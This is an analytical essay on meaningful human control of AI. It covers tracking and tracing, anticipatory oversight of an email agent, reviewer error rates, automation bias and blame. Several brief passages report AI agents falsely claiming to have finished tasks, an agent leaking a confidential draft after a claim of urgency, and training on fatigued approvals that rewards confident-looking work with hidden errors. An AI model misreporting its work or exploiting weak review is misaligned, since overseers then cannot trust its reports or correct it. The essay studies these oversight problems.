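The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but by detecting snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labelled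 a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits model that treats a change of bank as a warning sign has the same fault.

Tracking has to cover both facts and reasons. For example, a weapon would have to detect children at the target, and the attack would have to stop because of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each use, rather than demanding perfection.

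The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand the system's capabilities and understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be operating the system when the harm happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before he flies, he has a duty to check, or have someone check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, the caseworker should find out whether his screen lets him read the file and correct a wrong figure before he starts approving letters, and the developer should make this easy to find out.

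A system can pass one condition and fail the other. Suppose the benefits office uses a model from a supplier that has gone out of business. The model applies the income limit correctly, makes allowances for hardship, and changes its scores when the office enters a new limit, so it tracks the reasons that should decide a claim. But tracing fails, because the engineers who understood the model have gone, the head of the office thinks it is a simple calculator, and the caseworkers assume that someone more senior is responsible for it. In the opposite case, a developer discovers that her model penalises people for changing banks and knows that they may blame her, but she has not yet managed to remove the rule. Tracing succeeds, but tracking fails because the model does not respond to her reasons for treating those people fairly.

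Tracing can also fail because no single person has everything it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. Training might help, but a stricter law on commanders would not, because they already accept responsibility and lack knowledge of the weapon's limits.

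They consider another commander, who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. More surprisingly, they say that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she understands what she is doing. A system can therefore behave badly while under meaningful human control, which in this case only ensures that somebody is clearly to blame.

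### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for a single action. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio of a car that steers right. The driver wants to leave the highway, get home, go to bed early, and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simple and close in time to the action. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are broader and more remote.

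*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a self-driving car can respond well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. The car slows down when it should, merges smoothly and yields to pedestrians. But its driver planned to get home safely rather than quickly, and the car does not respond to that plan. On a wet night it might take a narrow back road to save four minutes. A driver who checked each manoeuvre would find nothing to correct, even though the journey was not the one she had planned.

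### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks belong to human beings, who may be designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the person operating it. For instance, a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules set by a public authority, even if its driver disagrees with them. People who disagree about values may therefore disagree about whether a system tracks the right reasons.

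Veluwenkamp found a further ambiguity, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it won't rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

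Other writers on meaningful human control had mostly assumed that a system should track motivating reasons, such as a driver's intentions. Veluwenkamp argues that this conflicts with Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control, which they started from. A drug addict has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she wants it and believes it will give her a high. But Fischer and Ravizza say she is not in control, because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. A theory that borrows their idea of control must therefore be about normative reasons too. At the benefits office, a manager may care most about clearing the backlog. A model that refused every incomplete claim would track that reason perfectly, but it ought to track the fact that a claimant is entitled to the money.

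This answer creates a difficulty because some supporters of the theory use tracking to decide who is responsible. They say that if a vehicle responds fully to its driver's intentions, the driver is fully responsible for what it does. Intentions belong to particular people, but normative reasons may not. A man may have a reason to visit his mother because she is his mother, and that reason is his in particular. But if the reason is only that the visit would create happiness, as a classical utilitarian would say, it is a reason for anyone, which philosophers call an agent-neutral reason. If all moral reasons are agent-neutral, the danger to a pedestrian gives the driver, the engineer and the regulator the same reason to prevent a crash. Knowing that the car should track that reason is then not enough to decide which of them is responsible when it fails to.

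Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit them to rejecting many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would then need a new justification for the theory. Or, as he prefers, they could assign responsibility using tracing instead of tracking.

The case of the commander who breaks the laws of war gives some support to his preference. If tracking concerns normative reasons, her weapon fails the tracking condition, because the presence of civilians is a reason not to attack whether or not she cares about it. She is still responsible, because she understood the weapon and her own position. It therefore seems better to use tracking to judge whether a system is fit for use, and tracing to judge who is responsible for what it does.

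### Four properties to design for

Engineers need something more specific than these two conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

- It has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it should operate, and it stays within that range.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations, such as the driver's and the car's understanding of each other's intentions.
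- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends a practice from the car industry, where designers specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which it ought to operate. They illustrate the difference with a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but should not.

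In one of their scenarios, an AI system scores recorded job interviews on the candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and only candidates above a set score advance. Neither the candidates nor the employer get an explanation of the scores. Suppose a recruiter sees only the list of people who passed. By the third property, the recruiter should not be responsible for the system's rejection of a good candidate, because the recruiter could not have known about her. The people who chose the system and set the passing score had more control and should bear more of the responsibility.

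In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel they have this sort of control. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a partly automated car. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash. In one mode, the driver and the automation applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. After each trial, the drivers rated statements based on three of the four properties, such as whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible.

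Drivers tended to feel less understood by the car when their steering conflicted more with the automation's. They also said they felt less in control when the car resisted them, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions helped. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because all the participants were aged 23 to 36 and from one university. The ratings also measure a feeling of control, which a driver could have even if the car ignored her plan to get home safely.

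### When approving every action defeats the purpose

A car at least has a driver who can watch it. AI agents, which plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal, may take so many small actions that nobody could usefully watch them all. The main example in Baum and colleagues is the Secretary Agent, which handles dozens of items an hour in the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges and declines meetings, and passes on anything that needs her attention.

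She could approve every action before the agent takes it. At forty actions an hour and a minute each, she would spend forty minutes of every hour supervising the agent. She could go faster by barely reading, but then her approval would mean little. Even if she never got tired, requiring her permission at every step would defeat the purpose of using the agent, which was to have it act on its own.

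A research leader who approves each action could also miss the most important mistakes. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. Or suppose it sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a plausible reason to see it, and confidential work circulates widely. Like the car on the back road, the agent responds to proximal reasons but not to distal ones. The research leader might notice the pattern in a monthly summary, but by then the students would have missed their meetings.

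### Setting the agenda in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that a supervisor should exercise much of her control before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As monitoring becomes harder, the supervisor has to do more of her work by planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

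Managers already delegate in much this way. But a human secretary gradually picks up what matters in a research group, and the leader can ask him whether he sees why something is important. Baum and colleagues think that nobody can rely on this with an AI agent. The research leader must therefore put her distal reasons into a "normative agenda", a written statement of the conditions under which the agent acts. It covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the circumstances in which it must hand a decision back to her. She might write three rules and one escalation condition:

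1. Handle routine correspondence, and offer every student who asks for supervision a meeting within five working days.
2. Do not send unpublished work to anyone outside the group unless all its authors have agreed.
3. Where no rule settles a request, give more weight to students' progress and colleagues' trust than to publicity.
4. If it is unclear whether someone may see a piece of work, send nothing and ask.

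An agenda like this cannot be a complete rulebook, because most of its rules have exceptions that nobody could list in advance. For example, the research leader may let the agent decline unsolicited media requests but want to hear from an old collaborator who is writing an article. The agent needs to know the reasons behind the rules to handle such cases.

An agenda needs mechanisms that make the agent follow it. Training can shape how the agent responds to reasons. The agent's own software can include restrictions, such as a block on certain tools, and outside systems can monitor its actions or call in a human.

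Many of the rules come from the research leader's roles. She owes students her time because she supervises them, and she must keep drafts confidential because her institution requires it. Baum and colleagues use this to answer Veluwenkamp's worry about agent-neutral reasons. Even if everyone has a reason to respect confidentiality, it enters this agenda as her duty. They accept that this answer works only where someone occupies such a role. But her responsibility seems to come mostly from the role itself. She would be responsible for protecting her students' drafts even if the agent ignored her agenda completely, so the answer does not show that tracking is what identifies the responsible person.

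### Specification, action and inspection

The research leader will not get the agenda right the first time. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which she specifies the agenda, the agent acts under it, and she inspects the results and revises the agenda. They call this a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. When she sees how many students the agent has turned away, she may realise that she cares more about supervision than she had specified. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose between two rules, or hear from students and colleagues who object to what it did.

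For this kind of control, the software must represent reasons with their exceptions, which a simple list of banned actions cannot do. It must keep records that the research leader can realistically read, since a million justifications would be useless to her. When she changes a rule, the change must reach the agent before the next inspection. Baum and colleagues argue that people should put off using a high-risk system that cannot meet these requirements. They doubt that agents now in use meet them, and cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Inspection therefore cannot rely on the agent's own reports.

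### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the research leader writes a sensible agenda and inspects the agent's work carefully, but the agent causes harm that nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that the leader must still answer for the harm, applying the strict moral answerability that Kiener, a co-author, had already defended. "Strict" comes from law, where some offences do not require intention, recklessness or negligence.

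Shoemaker objected that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The research leader had no chance to stop this particular message, but she had a chance to take precautions against leaks of confidential work. Taking precautions is itself a response to the reasons against such leaks, so she had the opportunity that answerability requires.

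Baum and colleagues connect this to the duty she had before anything went wrong. Her role requires her to guard against certain harms, and they argue that she does so by setting, checking and revising the agenda. A student whose work has leaked can therefore ask her whether the agenda was adequate and whether she inspected it often enough. She might show that the agent did nothing wrong, or admit that something went wrong but give a good excuse. If she can do neither, she may be to blame and may also owe the student an apology.

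Kiener's reply convincingly explains why she owes the student an answer. Her answer may explain no more than the engineer's or the manager's would at the benefits office, but Baum and colleagues insist that the student is entitled to one even when nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. The student is still better off than the woman who changed banks, who had no one to ask what precautions anyone had taken.

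### One message goes wrong

Suppose a man who left the research group last year and now works for a competing one writes to ask for "the latest draft" of a student's paper. The agent sends him the draft, and the student finds out when he mentions it at a conference.

According to the log, the agent checked the second rule and treated the man as a member of the group. He was still on the group's mailing list, and the agenda did not cover people who had left. The escalation condition did not apply, because the agent detected nothing unclear. Baum and colleagues would call this a specification failure, meaning that the agenda was incomplete or unsuitable. People often leave research groups, so the research leader could have foreseen the problem and is probably at fault, though not seriously.

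If some of the facts had been different, the failure would have been elsewhere.

| What happened | Type of failure | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda never said whether former members count as part of the group | Specification | The research leader |
| It excluded former members, but the software turned the rule into a block on outside email addresses, and the man had kept his old one | Translation | The provider of the agent |
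| The software represented the rule correctly, but the agent sent the draft because the man said it was urgent | Compliance | The provider |
| The agent had already sent him two drafts, and nobody had noticed them in the log | Inspection | The research leader if she did not read the log, or the provider if it was unreadable |

Even if none of these things went wrong, a co-author with permission to see the draft might ask for it, and a thief who had broken into his email account might then steal it. If nobody could reasonably have prevented this, the research leader would owe the student an answer but would not be to blame.

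More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. If the software mistranslated the rule, the provider must answer for the software, and the research leader must still answer to her student. Baum and colleagues stress that neither party's duty to answer reduces the other's.

Specification and translation will often be hard to tell apart. The research leader could say that any competent secretary would know that "the group" does not include someone who has left it. The provider could reply that she should have said so. The four types of failure help clarify what the two sides disagree about, but settling the disagreement requires a standard for how much common sense a user can expect from an agent, and there is no agreed standard yet.

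### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Moral luck occurs when people are judged differently because of things they could not control. Suppose two research leaders write the same agenda, which does not cover former members. A former member asks one of them for a draft, but nobody asks the other. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal does not remove this kind of luck but changes where it matters, so that much depends on whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up. They add that luck does not determine whether a research leader is answerable, only whether her answer justifies her, excuses her or leaves her open to blame.

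This seems too optimistic. The two research leaders were equally careless, but only one has an angry student asking for an answer, so luck still affects who has to answer in practice. Inspection could reduce this difference if both leaders tested their agendas beforehand. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out a draft agenda on simulated cases, and a made-up request from a former member would have exposed the gap in both agendas.

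Baum and colleagues also warn that an agenda can create an illusion of control. A research leader could have a carefully written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a record of every revision, none of which affected what the agent did. The researchers say their approach makes this illusion easier to detect but does not prevent it. The definition of tracking suggests that she could test for it by changing a rule, sending the agent some trial requests and seeing whether it behaves differently. If it doesn't, the agenda is not controlling the agent.

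Finding enough time for inspection is a harder problem. At forty items an hour, the agent would handle 1,600 in a forty-hour week. If the research leader spent an hour every Friday reading the log, she would have just over two seconds for each item. She could use software to group similar actions and point out unusual patterns, but she would then depend on it to show her what mattered. Baum and colleagues say it is an open question how well inspection works at large volumes, and at what point inspectors stop paying attention.

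## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A reviewer can correct a system's mistakes, but can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose that a system errs in a share *e* of cases, and that the reviewer overturns a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. If every output is a yes or a no, so that overturning a wrong one makes it right, review reduces the number of errors only when

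*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In a made-up example, the benefits office's system decides 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. The caseworker overturns 30% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones.

| | System wrong (50 claims) | System right (950 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker overturns | 15 errors corrected | 19 errors created |
| Caseworker approves | 35 errors remain | 931 decisions stay right |

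The office ends up with 54 wrong decisions, when it would have had 50 without the reviewer. He is fifteen times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. To reduce the number of errors, he would have to be more than 19 times as likely, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. That threshold would be four times if the system erred in 20% of cases and 99 times if it erred in 1%, so the better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

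An office that doesn't know its system's error rate can still test whether review reduces errors by checking a sample of the decisions its reviewers overturned. Review reduces errors only if the system was wrong in more than half of those decisions. In the example, the system was wrong in 15 out of 34, so review increased errors.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. If all 15 corrections restored money to people entitled to it, and all 19 new errors were payments to people who weren't, the office might reasonably think the trade-off was worthwhile.

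### Ignoring advice and copying it

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments on professional reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

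Some participants made their choices without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The researchers told participants using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic system as often as the fair one, but the Centre's own summaries are less clear about how often they followed either. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports only that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not it was fair. The paper supports both statements. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose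 that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This small influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Participants without AI tended to favour women. With the fair system, this preference disappeared, and with the generic one, participants discriminated against women. The reviewers therefore passed on some of the AI's bias even though they rejected much of its advice.

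It isn't obvious that participants should have rejected more of the advice. Most would have earned more by following either system every time, and the generic system was more accurate on the researchers' measure (91% against about 85% for hiring). A participant who overrode it to avoid discriminating would often have picked the weaker worker. Whether reviewers catch mistakes therefore depends on what counts as a mistake. In later interviews, the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override.

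In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found people much more willing to follow AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 participants picked candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. The trade publication HR Dive reports that their choices matched the recommendations of a moderately biased system and were only slightly less biased than those of a severely biased one. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

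The two designs may explain some of the difference. The professionals in Italy and Germany had written down their own preferences before seeing any advice, and could compare applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. In the American study, the candidates were equally good, so their résumés gave participants no reason to reject a recommendation, and no single choice was a mistake. The bias existed only across many choices, as with the research leader's agent that turned away students one at a time. A reviewer who judged each case on its merits would have had nothing to correct.

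### Recruiters who improved on the system

Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. For each job, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through these before searching the CV database, or skip them and only search. The study divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

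If recruiters had simply contacted the system's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations reached 0.813, and those who looked at them and then searched reached 0.854.

The comparison between the two groups of recruiters is weak because nobody assigned jobs to them at random. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed. The paper also reports a difference of 0.063 between the groups, but its own averages differ by 0.041. A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. In jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the system's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, the candidates recruiters contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.791, and the recruiters' own later searches had a ratio of 0.876.

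However, parity does not show that recruiters' choices were accurate. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. The main ratio covers everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suited the vacancy, so a recruiter could have raised it by contacting unsuitable women. Candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the ratio was higher, which gives some reassurance.

The recruiters also had a different job from the caseworker's. They were building their own list, using the recommendations as one source, rather than approving a finished decision. They viewed about 106 CVs and contacted about 23 people per vacancy. Jobindex had removed names and photos from the search results.

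### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The caseworker would make this error if he read the letter from the claimant's former employer and approved the refusal anyway. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. He also reports that London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

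Reviewers who seldom find errors also start to look less carefully. Kaya and Bogers recount an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI system and, with a good one, did worse than inexperienced colleagues. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". This effect makes the arithmetic worse, because *h* may fall when *e* does.

Reviewers may also have too little time to check each decision. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which leaves less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this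 may explain why the gender ratio varied so much from month to month.

Correcting an error usually takes more effort than approving it. To test the effect of this extra effort, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025). The researchers told the workers that the figures came from AI, but had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

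The workers who had to enter a figure rejected fewer of the system's figures, whether wrong or right, so both *h* and *f* fell. The extra effort made people more reluctant to intervene, but their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers.

Those percentages would not carry over to the benefits office, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. A reviewer who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. The high error rate also affects the study's finding that people with a poor opinion of AI were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures, which helped their overall accuracy because most of the figures were wrong. With a system that errs in 5% of cases, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

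Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a chance of a small bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. The type of error mattered more. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. In one table the figure was right, but workers needed specialist knowledge to see this, and only 21% accepted it.

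A caseworker might therefore be quite good at spotting that a date is April in the file but March on the screen. He would probably be much worse at noticing that a low score results from a bad rule about changing banks, especially if the screen does not show him the rule.

### Approving what an agent does

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that relies on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, argues that AI agents make all these problems worse. Users have to judge plans, tool calls and intermediate steps, often before the result exists. After enough requests for permission, they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents, for instance, trust that the agent will do what its plan says, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

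The paper extends an argument psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. A caseworker who has approved drafts for five years may no longer be able to decide a difficult claim without one, and a new caseworker may never learn how.

Poor review could also affect training, because developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve anything that looks confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals would teach agents to produce work like that, and errors would become harder to see. The paper describes this as a potential feedback loop, not an observed one. If it occurs, poor review now would lead to more hidden errors later. The simple arithmetic leaves this out because it treats *e* and *h* as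 independent.

The paper suggests several remedies. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do some of the work unaided, or review related actions together. Organisations could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and check whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. However, according to the paper, early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

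Critics might say that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. The paper's reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise. That difference shows only that adapting will be harder. Whether or not people adapt, the proposal to plant errors would let an office find out what its own reviewers catch.

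### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight. As Faas and colleagues explain them, a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have:

- causal power, the means to intervene and reduce the risk;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it;
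- self-control, so that they are not, for example, exhausted or drunk;
- fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly.

The caseworker may fall short on all four, because he cannot correct a wrong record, may see only a score and a draft, tires over a long day, and has a quota that rewards speed over care.

In the hiring and lending experiment, participants seem to have met the first three conditions reasonably well. They could choose whomever they liked, knew how the generic system treated gender and nationality, and had only 12 decisions to make. But the researchers paid them for picking strong performers, and in interviews the professionals put their employer's interests before their own views of fairness. They may have had fitting intentions for finding good workers, but not for preventing discrimination.

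Because all four conditions are necessary, improving one may achieve nothing. For example, an office could give the caseworker the full file but only forty seconds to read it. Even if it met each condition to some degree, it would have to measure *h* and *f* to know whether it had met them well enough.

### Can mandatory review do harm?

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, but he thinks an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the decisions. Others rely on human discretion, but he cites evidence that American judges often use theirs to detain people whom a risk assessment recommended releasing, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining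 it. Explaining the algorithm's output is a common way to support oversight, but it can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

Green's second criticism is that requiring a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, but allowed courts to consider its scores in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that must not affect the sentence, and that if the score may affect it, the judge's discretion has not removed the worry about errors and bias. He argues that if a government would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

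He adds that such policies move responsibility from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff, who can take the blame for a system they could barely control. Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a moral crumple zone.

A defender of mandatory review could reply that much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer has no fact to check. In the benefits case, the reviewer can check the wages against a letter in the file that shows when the job ended. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study did well on errors of this sort. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the errors of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. On this view, the law should require review where people can check something and show that they do, instead of abandoning review.

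This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes Green's main point, that a reviewer's presence is not evidence of protection. Green also opposes letting governments use unchecked algorithms. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has to prove whether oversight works, and Green is right to put that burden on the agency. An office that offers review as a safeguard ought to know whether its caseworkers remove more errors than they add. Software could often check the errors that are easiest for people to check, so the office should also consider comparing the earnings feed with employers' records automatically.

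### Is a reviewer to blame for a missed mistake?

A low catch rate describes how a group performed under certain conditions, so it does not settle whether this caseworker could have caught this error. If the employer's letter was one click away and he had time to open it, he is not excused just because most of his colleagues would not have opened it either, since they may all have been careless. But if careful colleagues working at the same pace also miss such letters, he probably did as much as anyone could expect.

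Planted errors could help to show whether the caseworker was careless or his working conditions caused him to miss mistakes. Suppose the office adds 20 wrongful refusals to the queue, each with a letter in the file that contradicts the earnings record. If most other caseworkers catch nearly all of them and he catches none, he has probably been careless. If nobody catches them, the screen or the quota is more likely to be the cause.

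Automation bias complicates this, because the caseworker may sincerely believe he weighed the letter when he had already deferred to the score. On Zimmerman and Rosen's strict view, he would be blameless unless he had earlier knowingly failed to guard against the bias. A more moderate view is that his blame depends on what he could have done about the bias. If his training explained it and he could have read each file before looking at the score, it is fair to ask why he didn't. If the score fills the screen as soon as he opens a claim, the question is better put to whoever designed the system.

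The catch rate is also a poor measure of how well a caseworker did his job. A conscientious caseworker who overturned 34 of 1,000 decisions, 19 of them wrongly, would leave 54 errors. A lazier one who approved all 1,000 unread would leave 50, but he could not give any claimant a reason for approving her refusal. The conscientious caseworker could explain each decision he overturned, and he might have made his 19 mistakes honestly and with reasonable care.

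The research gives more reason to blame the manager than the caseworker. A manager who knows how reviewers perform under pressure, and still relies on a hurried review to protect claimants, can hardly call the missed errors unforeseeable. This does not excuse a caseworker who ignored a letter he had time to read, because both can be at fault for the same refusal.

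## Who gets the blame, and who deserves it?

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the benefits office refused a claimant because of out-of-date wage records, and names the caseworker who approved the letter. He may feel guilty, or he may feel that it had little to do with him. Readers may blame him, his manager or "the algorithm". None of these reactions establishes who deserves the blame, because a careful person can feel guilty about something they could not have prevented and many people can be angry with the wrong person.

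Psychologists can measure how responsible people feel and whom observers blame, but these measurements alone cannot establish who deserves blame. That depends on what a person did, what they knew and what else they could have done.

### How responsible the person in the loop feels

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights. When something went wrong, such as bad weather, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the person's group. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

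People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly, so having some choice seemed to matter more than the number of options. However, people with one action had also made better decisions in the first nine flights, so they may have felt less responsible partly because they had crashed less often.

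According to the abstract, participants' ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results include a statistically significant difference between people with one action and people with six. It is therefore uncertain whether people assigned the AI the responsibility they stopped feeling themselves. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly.

Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, yet people with several possible actions felt more responsible than people with one. A designer could exploit this by giving a reviewer options that achieve nothing, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". They think rejecting every action was a pseudo-choice in their own experiment, because it could not resolve the emergency, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. At the benefits office, a "return" button might send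 a claim back to the same model, which would give it the same score and put the same letter back in the queue. The caseworker might feel he had decided something, but the button would give him no control over the refusal.

Working with AI can also make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine processing bank loans in a team of two that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story indicated which team member was at fault. People gave themselves 7 to 10 points more responsibility, out of 100, when their teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This seemed to be because they saw the AI as less autonomous. Their views on whether it had a mind did not seem to explain the effect.

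Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, and their participants only imagined doing the job. Their result is compatible with the drone experiment because the AI system there took choices away from the person, while the AI teammate in their studies replaced a colleague who could have shared the blame.

### Cheating through a machine

If people feel less responsible for what a machine does for them, they may ask it to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a standard cheating experiment in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more for higher reported numbers, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it.

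| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose the examples used to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

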